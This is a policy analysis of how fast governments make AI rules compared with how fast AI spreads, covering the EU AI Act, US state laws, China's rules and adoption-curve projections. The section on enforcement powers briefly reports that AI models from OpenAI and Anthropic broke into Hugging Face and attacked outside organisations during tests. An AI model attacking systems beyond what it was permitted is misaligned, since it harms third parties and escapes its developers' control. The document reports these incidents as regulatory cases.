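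If law inevitably comes too late, the people who build a technology get to set its terms in the meantime, and nobody can be blamed for it. *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), by Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, gives an example. In 1975 leading biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on precautions for combining DNA from different organisms. They concentrated on keeping dangerous organisms inside the laboratory and excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda. The article argues that self-regulation was, for many American biomedical scientists, "a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention", and it worked. When genetically modified crops later left the laboratory, existing law already required environmental reviews, but enforcement was late, and activists had to sue to make the authorities carry them out.

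Some supporters of industry welcome the lag. Thierer writes that many advocates of innovation will see the pacing problem as a "pacing benefit", and he thinks they are generally right, though he accepts that some technologies need oversight. Margan describes companies that grow as fast as they can in legally doubtful markets until they have too many users for a government to ban them. The tactic is nicknamed "Travis's law", after Uber's former chief executive Travis Kalanick.

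But scholars draw different conclusions from the claim that law is always present. Dickinson uses it to argue for fewer new statutes, because the general law of fraud, contract and injury already applies to AI as it did to the printing press. Kreps similarly notes that courts are using the Copyright Act of 1976 to decide whether AI companies may train models on other people's writing. Jasanoff and her co-authors conclude nearly the opposite, that the public should have a larger say before a technology's course is settled.

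Ogburn's accident cases show that a law can exist without meeting the need it addresses. English and American judges responded to industrial accidents early, in rulings of 1837 and 1841, but they did so by giving employers a new defence, under which an injured worker could recover nothing if another employee had caused the accident. Later laws weakened such defences, but in samples from New York and Pennsylvania taken shortly before compensation laws arrived, a quarter to a third of the families of married men killed at work still received nothing. For half a century, workers had law that did not meet their need. By that standard the governance lag was real, although measuring it requires a judgement about what workers were owed.

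The right to be forgotten, which lets Europeans ask search engines to remove outdated links about them, can be counted as either a slow legal response or an old law applied to a new technology. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha observe that it emerged only after 20 years of growing internet traffic, as people gradually learned what a permanent public record could do to them. The EU's highest court established the right in 2014, in a case against Google, but derived it from the 1995 data protection directive, which was adopted before Google existed.

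## How fast have governments made rules for AI?

The European Union took five years and three months to go from proposing an AI law to having the power to fine companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Chinese regulators had rules for public chatbots in force four months after publishing a draft. Both figures count from the published draft, not from when a rule was first needed.

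### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament then had to settle their own positions and negotiate a common text. The dates below come mainly from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024).

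| Stage | Ended | Months | Models released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Council position | 6 December 2022 | 19.5 | ChatGPT |
| Council position to Parliament position | 14 June 2023 | 6.3 | GPT-4 |
| Parliament position to political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 5.8 | Llama 2, Gemini |
| Agreement to entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 7.8 | GPT-4o |
| Entry into force to duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 12 | OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 |
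| Duties to enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 12 | GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview |

The stages add up to about 63 months. Lawmakers spent the first 39 on the law itself. The AI Act took 37 months from proposal to adoption, compared with 51 for the GDPR. The last 24 months, more than a third of the total, were notice periods that lawmakers deliberately wrote into the Act so that companies and regulators could prepare.

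### Adding general-purpose models

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by what people use it for, with strict rules for software that screens job applicants and none for spam filters. A model that could do both tasks, and thousands of others, did not fit either group.

Gstrein and colleagues say that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, considers this account incomplete. In a public consultation in August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group where Uuk heads European policy, and others warned about the gap in the draft Act's coverage of general-purpose AI. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that November that such systems might need their own rules, and France pressed the point in 2022. Uuk is defending his own organisation's foresight, but the dates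 support his account. The Council agreed to put some obligations on providers of general-purpose systems six days after ChatGPT's launch, far too soon for the launch to have been the cause.

ChatGPT made the rules more urgent and probably stricter. Six and a half months after its launch, Parliament proposed a separate, tiered set of rules for these models, and the December 2023 agreement kept a version of them. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Open-source models face fewer duties unless they are among the most capable.

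The EU was able to agree on rules just over 12 months after ChatGPT's release because a bill had already been proposed. It needed another 32 months before it could enforce them. The governance lag for general-purpose models is 44 months if the need for rules began with ChatGPT's release, and 60 if it began with the warnings of August 2021.

Lawmakers left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. A small group of appointed experts wrote it, and nearly a thousand participants commented on drafts. The experts started at the end of September 2024, missed a deadline in May 2025 and published the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

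### Duties without penalties, then a first test

Companies had duties under the AI Act for a year before anyone could enforce them. During that year the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, held "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies, according to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, pull a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The one-year wait was nearly twice as long as the adaptation buffer for hacking.

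In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the first test of the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the Commission gained those powers only days later. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but formal proceedings had not begun. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

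On that schedule, the Commission would open a formal case five or six months after OpenAI's disclosure, and a decision would come later. The first large fine under the GDPR came eight months after that law began to apply, and eight months from August 2026 would be April 2027.

The Commission may also lack the authority, because the AI Act exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures. If those lawyers are right, the governance lag for harm done inside laboratories continues even though the law is in force.

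The AI Office is also small for its task. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

### Standards and the postponed rules

The strict rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were the core of the 2021 proposal but will be the last to apply. They were due on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts. The rules due in December 2027 will apply 79 months after the proposal, and 16 months after enforcement begins for rules that were not in the proposal.

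The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were not ready, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. A standard turns a general demand, such as "manage the risks", into steps that an engineer can carry out and an inspector can check. Under EU law, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Without one, each company has to guess what will satisfy the authorities. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The postponement was also part of a wider EU drive to simplify rules for business.

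Standards bodies are slow elsewhere too. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that Chris Meserole, head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, said an international standard on managing AI risk had taken four to five years to develop, which he considered far too long. The period from ChatGPT's launch to December 2026 is four years. Standards committees work by consensus among national delegations, and most of their members have other jobs. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice could settle disagreements themselves and finished in nine months.

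Postponing the rules took much less time than making them. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the Council and Parliament agreed on it on 7 May 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the publication date as 24 July. The law took effect three days later, six days before the original deadline. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

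### States move first in the United States

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, but California has a state law. State senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, met heavy opposition from industry, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was introduced on 7 January 2025. The legislature passed it on 13 September, Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*.

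SB 53 therefore took a little under 12 months, or 23 counting from the introduction of SB 1047. The second attempt was quick partly because it required less. *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, calls it "pared-back". Large developers must publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, but the state does not approve their models.

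New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, but the law will take effect a year later than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. A bill with those changes followed in January and brought the text closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier model bill in mid-2026.

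The US government has acted fastest on AI through executive orders, which presidents can undo just as quickly. In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months later.

Trump and his allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI rules into the budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt had just failed when Trump signed an order against state AI laws on 11 December, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state's law. The order instead sets up a task force to challenge state laws and withholds some federal money from states that keep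 laws conflicting with the order, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order.

Two federal drafts in 2026 would have combined national rules with limits on the states. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a House draft that would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By then, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*,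 2026).

Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so all of these will have to start again in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could bring a federal standard, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026).

Congress has acted faster on a single harm with identifiable victims. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Senators first introduced it in June 2024, and Trump signed it 11 months later. In January 2026, the Senate passed a related bill that would let victims sue, while other AI bills in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) had only been introduced.

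### China's rules for specific uses

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has written rules for AI one use at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video, took effect in March 2022, six months after the draft. Its rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023, just under 12 months after the draft. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version, issued with six other agencies, took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch.

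The regulator could move this fast because it used powers from existing cybersecurity and data laws and needed no vote in the legislature. It also dropped some of the draft's stricter demands and, much as in Europe, exempted systems not offered to the public, such as those used for research or inside companies. Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion had to pass a security assessment before launch. The rules came into force slightly before these chatbots reached the general public in China. Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot to everyone on 31 August 2023, sixteen days after the rules took effect.

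China has moved much more slowly on a general AI law. The government announced in June 2023 that it was preparing one. More than three years later, on 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). The announcement gave no date for a law.

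### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments in a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons agreed in November 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

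Decisions under this treaty need consensus, so any one government, including those with the most advanced weapons, can hold up the rest. International agreements on AI can move faster without that obstacle. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, adopted a convention on AI and human rights in May 2024, about two years after talks began. But the convention excludes national defence and binds only the countries that ratify it.

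### Old laws, new cases

Courts and agencies could apply existing laws to AI without waiting for these new ones. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The authority was enforcing the GDPR, which had applied since 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI added privacy information and controls, and the service returned four weeks later.

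The fastest case was in the United States. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law, which made such calls illegal without the recipient's consent. The FCC was already conducting an inquiry on the subject.

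Judges have been equally quick when the wrongdoing was familiar. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers over a court filing from three months earlier that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He needed no new rule, because lawyers were already required to check what they file.

Courts take longer to settle questions that existing law does not clearly answer. The first major rulings on whether companies may train generative AI on copyrighted books without permission came in June 2025, 31 months after ChatGPT's launch. One federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Another ruled for Meta but warned that authors with better evidence of lost sales could win such a case. Higher courts do not have to follow either ruling.

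### What separates months from years

The table orders the cases by how long they took. Their starting points differ because an agency reacts to an event, while a legislature works from a draft.

| Measure | Counted from | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | Ruling, February 2024 | 0.6 |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | Order, March 2023 | 4 |
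| China's rules on generative AI | Draft, April 2023 | In force, August 2023 | 4 |
| EU postponement of high-risk rules | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 |
| EU Code of Practice | Start of drafting, September 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | 9 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 |
| International AI risk standard | Start of work | Publication | 48–60 |
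| EU rules for general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 63 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | Due to apply, December 2027 | 79 |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Decision to hold talks, November 2013 | Decision to start on rules, November 2026 | 156 |

Most of the short times were possible because regulators already had the authority to act, as was also the case after the 2010 share crash. The FCC, the Italian authority and the Chinese regulator all used powers that lawmakers had given them years before.

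The number of parties that can block a decision also matters. Five commissioners decided the question of AI voices. SB 53 needed one legislature and one governor, the AI Act needed the Parliament and a large majority of 27 governments, and the weapons talks need every country to agree. China's regulator writes narrow rules in months, while its general AI law, which has to go through the legislature, has taken more than three years so far, so the pattern is not just a difference between democracies and other states.

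The quick measures also tend to be narrower or shorter-lived. Italy's ban ended after four weeks, Biden's order lasted 15 months, and SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The AI Act took five years partly because it covers products from toys to the most capable models, and few of its rules could work until somebody had written standards and hired inspectors.

Lawmakers could have given companies less notice. The AI Act gave developers of general-purpose models a year before their duties began and another year before anyone could penalise them. When the same lawmakers banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, they gave companies about four months to comply.

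## How much time do realistic diffusion curves leave regulators?

The time left to regulators is the number of years until AI use reaches a level that matters, minus the years it takes to make and enforce rules. If the result is negative, people live with the effects for that many years before regulators can enforce a rule.

Among recent laws, California's SB 53 took 12 months and the EU's rules on general-purpose models took 63. Estimating when AI use will reach a given level requires fitting a curve to survey results and extending it into the future. The most regular surveys are American, so the dates below are for the United States.

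### Fitting the curve to the surveys

The log odds of adoption are the natural logarithm of the share already reached divided by the share still to go. On a logistic curve, they rise by exactly k every year, so two surveys are enough to calculate k.

In August 2024, 44.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, so the log odds of use were ln(44.6/55.4), or −0.216. In May 2026 the share was 61.8% and the log odds were 0.480. The log odds rose by 0.696 in 1.75 years, so k is 0.40 per year and the growth duration is 4.39/0.40, or 11 years.

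The *Real-Time Population Survey* listing in ALFRED, the St. Louis Fed's archive of economic data, shows that the series on work hours assisted by AI begins in the last quarter of 2024, one quarter after the series on users. The rise from 4.1% to 6.3% therefore took 18 months, which gives a k of 0.30. Over 21 months, k would be 0.26.

| Measure | Start | May 2026 | Assumed ceiling | k | Growth duration in years |
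|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI at all | 44.6%, August 2024 | 61.8% | 100% | 0.40 | 11 |
| People who use AI at all | 44.6%, August 2024 | 61.8% | 80% | 0.57 | 8 |
| Workers who use AI for their job | 33.3%, August 2024 | 45.2% | 100% | 0.29 | 15 |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1%, November 2024 | 6.3% | 100% | 0.30 | 15 |

The time until use reaches a given level is the log odds of that level minus today's log odds, divided by k. For work hours, today's log odds are −2.70, and the log odds of 50% are zero. At a k of 0.30 a year, AI would therefore assist half of all American work hours in nine years, in 2035. It would assist a quarter of them in the autumn of 2031.

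These speeds are high but have precedents. The k of 0.30 for work hours is nearly twice the median of 0.16 that Greene and colleagues found for older technologies, and about half the 0.61 of the newest technology in their data. AI would assist half of all work hours by 2043 if k were 0.16, and by late 2030 if it were 0.61.

### How fragile the fits are

A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling has two free parameters, k and the midpoint, so it can pass exactly through any two points. It therefore fits any two surveys perfectly, even if adoption actually followed a differently shaped path.

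For the share of workers who use AI for their job, k depends heavily on the starting point. It is 0.29 measured from August 2024, but 0.40 measured from that November, when the share dipped to 31.0%. Moving the start by three months shortens the growth duration from 15 years to 11.

The series on work hours starts in the same quarter as that dip. If chance lowered the hours figure by the same proportion as the user figure, the true starting point was nearer 4.4%, k falls to about 0.26, and AI assists half of all work hours in late 2036 instead of 2035.

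Estimates from short intervals are even less reliable. Edison Research polls found weekly use of 52% in February 2026 and 65% in May, which implies a k of about 2. At that speed, 90% of adults would be weekly users by March 2027. That k is also twice the highest speed that Greene and colleagues considered plausible for any technology.

More surveys help estimate k but not the ceiling. A line through all eight quarterly figures for overall use gives a k of 0.39 with a 100% ceiling and 0.55 with an 80% ceiling. Both curves fit about equally well, and they will differ clearly only when use gets close to 80%.

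For work hours, even the shape of the curve is uncertain. If the share of hours assisted by AI kept rising in a straight line, at about 1.5 percentage points a year, it would reach half around 2056 instead of 2035. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a related series on the share of work hours that AI saves, is weak evidence for the logistic curve. The share saved rose by 24% in the nine months to August 2025 and by another 24% in the nine months to May 2026, and a logistic curve predicts constant percentage growth at low levels. However, the share saved hardly moved in the last quarter, and a straight line fits these figures nearly as well.

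The present level of assisted hours is also uncertain. The 4.1% for November 2024 is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, because survey respondents report only roughly how long they used AI. AI reaches half of all hours in late 2038 if the true figures lie at the bottom of that range throughout, and in 2033 if they lie at the top.

### A law as slow as the AI Act

The table shows how widely Americans would be using AI when an AI law proposed in December 2026 takes effect, depending on how long that takes. The columns for work hours use the historical median k of 0.16, the fitted value of 0.30, and double the fitted value.

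| Time from proposal to force | In force | People who use AI at all | Hours assisted, k = 0.16 | Hours assisted, k = 0.30 | Hours assisted, k = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, like SB 53 | December 2027 | 75% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| 39 months, like the AI Act without its notice periods | March 2030 | 88% | 11% | 18% | 40% |
| 63 months, like the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | March 2032 | 94% | 15% | 28% | 69% |
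| 79 months, like the AI Act's high-risk rules | July 2033 | 97% | 17% | 37% | 83% |

At any plausible rate of adoption, a law that took as long as the AI Act would take effect after almost everyone had started using AI. Most people already use it, so it is too late for any rule meant to take effect before the public adopts chatbots. The same law could still take effect while AI assisted a minority of work hours, unless use deepens much faster than it has so far.

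Whether that is early enough depends on the level of adoption at which the effects become serious, which nobody knows. When factories electrified, manufacturing productivity surged only after electric motors supplied about half of factory power. The same threshold may not apply to AI, because an assisted hour can mean anything from a spelling check to a finished report. The next table therefore shows the time left for three levels, again for a law that takes 63 months from December 2026.

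| Level of assisted work hours that matters | Years left, k = 0.16 | Years left, k = 0.30 | Years left, k = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.7 | −4.2 | −5.0 |
| 25% | +4.2 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
| 50% | +11.0 | +3.2 | −1.3 |

If the effects become serious when AI assists a quarter of work hours, the law arrives four years early at the historical median speed, six months late at the current speed, and three years late at double the current speed. The choice of threshold matters just as much. With k at 0.30, the law arrives four years late if the threshold is 10% of hours and three years early if it is 50%.

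Each of these unknowns can therefore shift the answer by more than seven years. A legislature can shift it by less, since passing a law in 12 months instead of 63 gains a little over four years. At the current speed, though, that gain would turn the six-month delay at the 25% level into a margin of almost four years.

### Changing the assumptions

Many jobs may never involve much AI, which would lower the ceiling on adoption. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon 2025), a Penn Wharton Budget Model analysis, estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of current GDP. A share of GDP is not a share of work hours, but suppose AI-assisted hours also level off at 40%. The fitted k rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, because the ceiling has little influence on growth this early in the curve. In March 2032, AI would assist 22% of hours instead of 28%.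 It would reach a quarter of all hours in early 2033, more than a year later than without the limit, and would never reach half.

In the short run, a lower ceiling has the opposite effect on the number of users. The curve has to fit the same survey figures, so if the ceiling is only 80%, use must already be close to that limit and approaching it more steeply.

AI agents could do some of the work that makes firms slow to adopt AI, such as connecting it to their files. In January 2028, AI would assist about 10% of work hours. If agents doubled the steepness of the adoption curve from then on, that share would reach 50% by September 2031 and 57% in March 2032, when the law takes effect.

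AI use may also deepen without AI agents if workers carry their skills from one task to the next, as Equitable Growth's working paper suggests. Hours of use could then grow faster as the many recent users gain experience.

Agents could also make the survey misleading, because it counts only the time people spend using AI. One forecaster in the panel study described below asked how to count a legal brief that used to take five hours and now takes half an hour with AI. Assisted hours could level off or fall while AI did more of the work, so a regulator waiting for the series to reach 25% might never see it happen.

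Adoption could stall because of strict rules, high costs or a loss of trust. A three-year pause from May 2026 would delay every later date by three years, and AI would be assisting 14% of hours at the time of the March 2032 law. A decline could delay those dates longer, and one of the three surveys in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monitor already shows work use falling.

Epoch AI lists a shortage of computing power among the factors that could slow adoption. Such a shortage would limit heavy use first and hardly affect occasional use.

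### What forecasters expect

The most relevant forecast comes from a panel of 339 experts in computer science, economics, industry and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, surveys them regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to assist 8% of American work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The curve fitted above gives 8% to 10% during 2027 and 17% to 21% during 2030.

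This agreement is partly accidental. The researchers had shown the panel a starting level of 2%, from an early version of the survey, which was later revised to about 4%. The experts' forecast of 18% therefore implied ninefold growth. Starting from the revised level, the same k would give about 30% in 2030. It isn't clear whether the experts had in mind a level for 2030 or a rate of growth, so their forecast supports anything from 18% to 30%.

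The experts' forecasts for 2030 also varied widely, with the middle half running from 9% to 30%. Starting from 6.3% in May 2026, a logistic curve through 9% has a k of about 0.09 and would not reach half of all hours until around 2055. A curve through 30% has a k of 0.45 and would reach half in 2032. Experts who expected more use noted that AI is now built into office software people already have, while those who expected less emphasised manual work and slow organisations. The panel thought AI's unreliability and the difficulty of integrating it into firms were the factors most likely to slow adoption, ahead of regulation and cost.

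One of the panel's forecasts of what AI can do has held up much worse. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still running, METR, which measures this, put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

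AI-assisted hours, by contrast, stayed close to a slow curve while the models improved quickly. This fits the argument that organisations limit the speed of diffusion more than the technology does. But the latest figure for hours is from May 2026, before much of that year's progress, so it would not include any later jump.

In 2025, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to corporate card payments collected by the company Ramp and projected that about 80% of American businesses would be paying for AI by 2028, which implies a k of roughly 0.6. Epoch AI warned that Ramp's customers may be early adopters. AI use in the Census Bureau's survey grew at a similar pace, rising 68% in the year to September 2025 according to Allen, but from a much lower level. If that pace continues from 18% in late 2025, the share of firms will reach 80% only in early 2031. The two dates are about three years apart because the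 sources give different estimates of how many firms already use AI.

Forecasts put AI's economic effects later than its use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet expected economic growth to stay close to its trend. Many of them cited the decades between the spread of earlier technologies and their effect on productivity. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, before a law taking force in March 2032 would apply.

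Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which combines the predictions of many forecasters, forecasts that American employment will be 1% higher in 2027 than in 2025, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. Official projections that leave out large effects of AI show growth of about 3% over a decade. Most of the job losses in the Hub's forecasts come after 2030, which leaves time for a law as slow as the AI Act. One forecaster expects new companies built around AI to take several years to displace existing ones, and notes that the number of photo-processing jobs halved in five years after digital cameras had made the work obsolete. A single occupation can therefore shrink faster than legislators can respond, even if total employment barely changes.

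Arnon projects a smaller effect, with AI raising productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075, and boosting growth most in the early 2030s. Workers already report that AI saves them 2.2% of their hours, more than the projected gain for 2035. The two figures are compatible if workers overestimate the savings or spend some of the saved time on things other than work, which Metaculus' forecasters call "dark leisure".

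Some effects, such as emotional dependence on AI companions, depend on the number of regular users rather than on work hours. A July 2025 poll found that 6% of American adults used AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel expected 10% in 2027, 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. This growth is slow, with a k of about 0.2 up to 2030 and 0.1 afterwards, so a law in force by March 2032 would arrive when about one adult in six was a daily user. But 6% of American adults is already about 16 million people. If dependence among that many users is enough to justify a rule, that point was reached before anyone proposed one.

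### When the adaptation buffer sets the deadline

For hacking and other effects that need only one capable user, the time left is the adaptation buffer minus the time it takes to make rules. The table shows this in months, using the three-month gap that Sebastian Raschka found between the best closed and open-weight models overall, the roughly 6.5-month gap that Epoch AI found for hacking, and the 22-month lag that was the longest one expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel saw in past data.

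| How long rules take | Buffer of 3 months | Buffer of 6.5 months | Buffer of 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling under an existing law, like the one on AI voices (0.6 months) | +2.4 | +5.9 | +21.4 |
| China's rules on generative AI (4 months) | −1 | +2.5 | +18 |
| SB 53 (12 months) | −9 | −5.5 | +10 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models (63 months) | −60 | −56.5 | −41 |

The figures assume that officials start work on the day the first model with the capability exists. That is generous to regulators, because a company may keep such a model to itself for months, and the Chinese figure excludes the time before the regulator published its draft.

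What matters in this table is the length of the buffer, the time by which open-weight models trail closed ones, and not the steepness of the adoption curve, which doesn't appear in it. The experts probably expected a longer buffer than has materialised. Their median forecasts have open-weight models scoring 37% on a set of difficult tests in 2027 and 53% in 2030, against 50% and 70% for closed models. If those medians are read as two paths, the open models trail by nearly two years in 2027 and by two and a half in 2030. A law like SB 53 could arrive in time with buffers that long, but not with the gaps measured in late 2026.

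A new law can meet such a deadline only if work on it starts before the capability exists. If the gap for hacking holds, an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. To be ready by then, a law that takes 12 months would have needed a draft in the autumn of 2025, and one that takes 63 months a proposal in the summer of 2021. The AI Act, proposed in April 2021, gave the European Commission its enforcement powers in August 2026, two or three months before the expected date. But its duties fall on the companies that provide models, so it does little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded one.

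Faster diffusion is better when organisations have to protect themselves. If 10% of hospitals use AI to find security holes in their own systems, and the practice spreads with a k of 0.40, half will do so after five and a half years. At the median k for older technologies, it would take almost 14 years.

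## Should regulators act early or wait?

Regulators deciding when to act face what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, the British scholar who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, changing it is cheap, but nobody can foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and firms may depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's cases is leaded petrol. Refineries and engine makers had both adapted to the additive, so removing it meant changing both industries.

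Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this, so he advised decision-makers to assume they would sometimes be wrong and to prefer choices whose mistakes they could notice early and reverse easily. By that standard, passing a strict law that will never be repealed and waiting for irreversible harm are both poor choices.

### Does slow diffusion soften the dilemma?

When a technology spreads slowly, regulators can see some of its effects before most users depend on it. On the curve fitted to American survey data, AI use at work reaches 10% of hours in early 2028 and 25% in autumn 2031, almost four years later. A legislature as quick as California's could study the effects for more than two years after use reaches 10% and still have a law in force before it reaches 25%. The EU could not do this at the pace it took with its rules for general-purpose models.

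Chatbots are also easier to change after they are widely used than cars were, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user at once. Change would be harder for firms that have reorganised their work around AI, but few have done so yet.

Slow diffusion does not help with harms that a single capable actor can cause, because the first visible harm may be a successful attack. Open-weight models are an extreme case of Collingridge's dilemma, because a developer can change or withhold a model until release but cannot recall it afterwards. But developers test models for hacking ability before release, so evidence of this danger can exist much earlier than Collingridge expected, although regulators see it only if developers share it.

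### The case for waiting

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the financial concept of a "real option" to regulation. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. It is valuable because a firm can learn more before committing its money. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, and that a widening gap between technology and law is often a reason to wait. He adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, since more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it.

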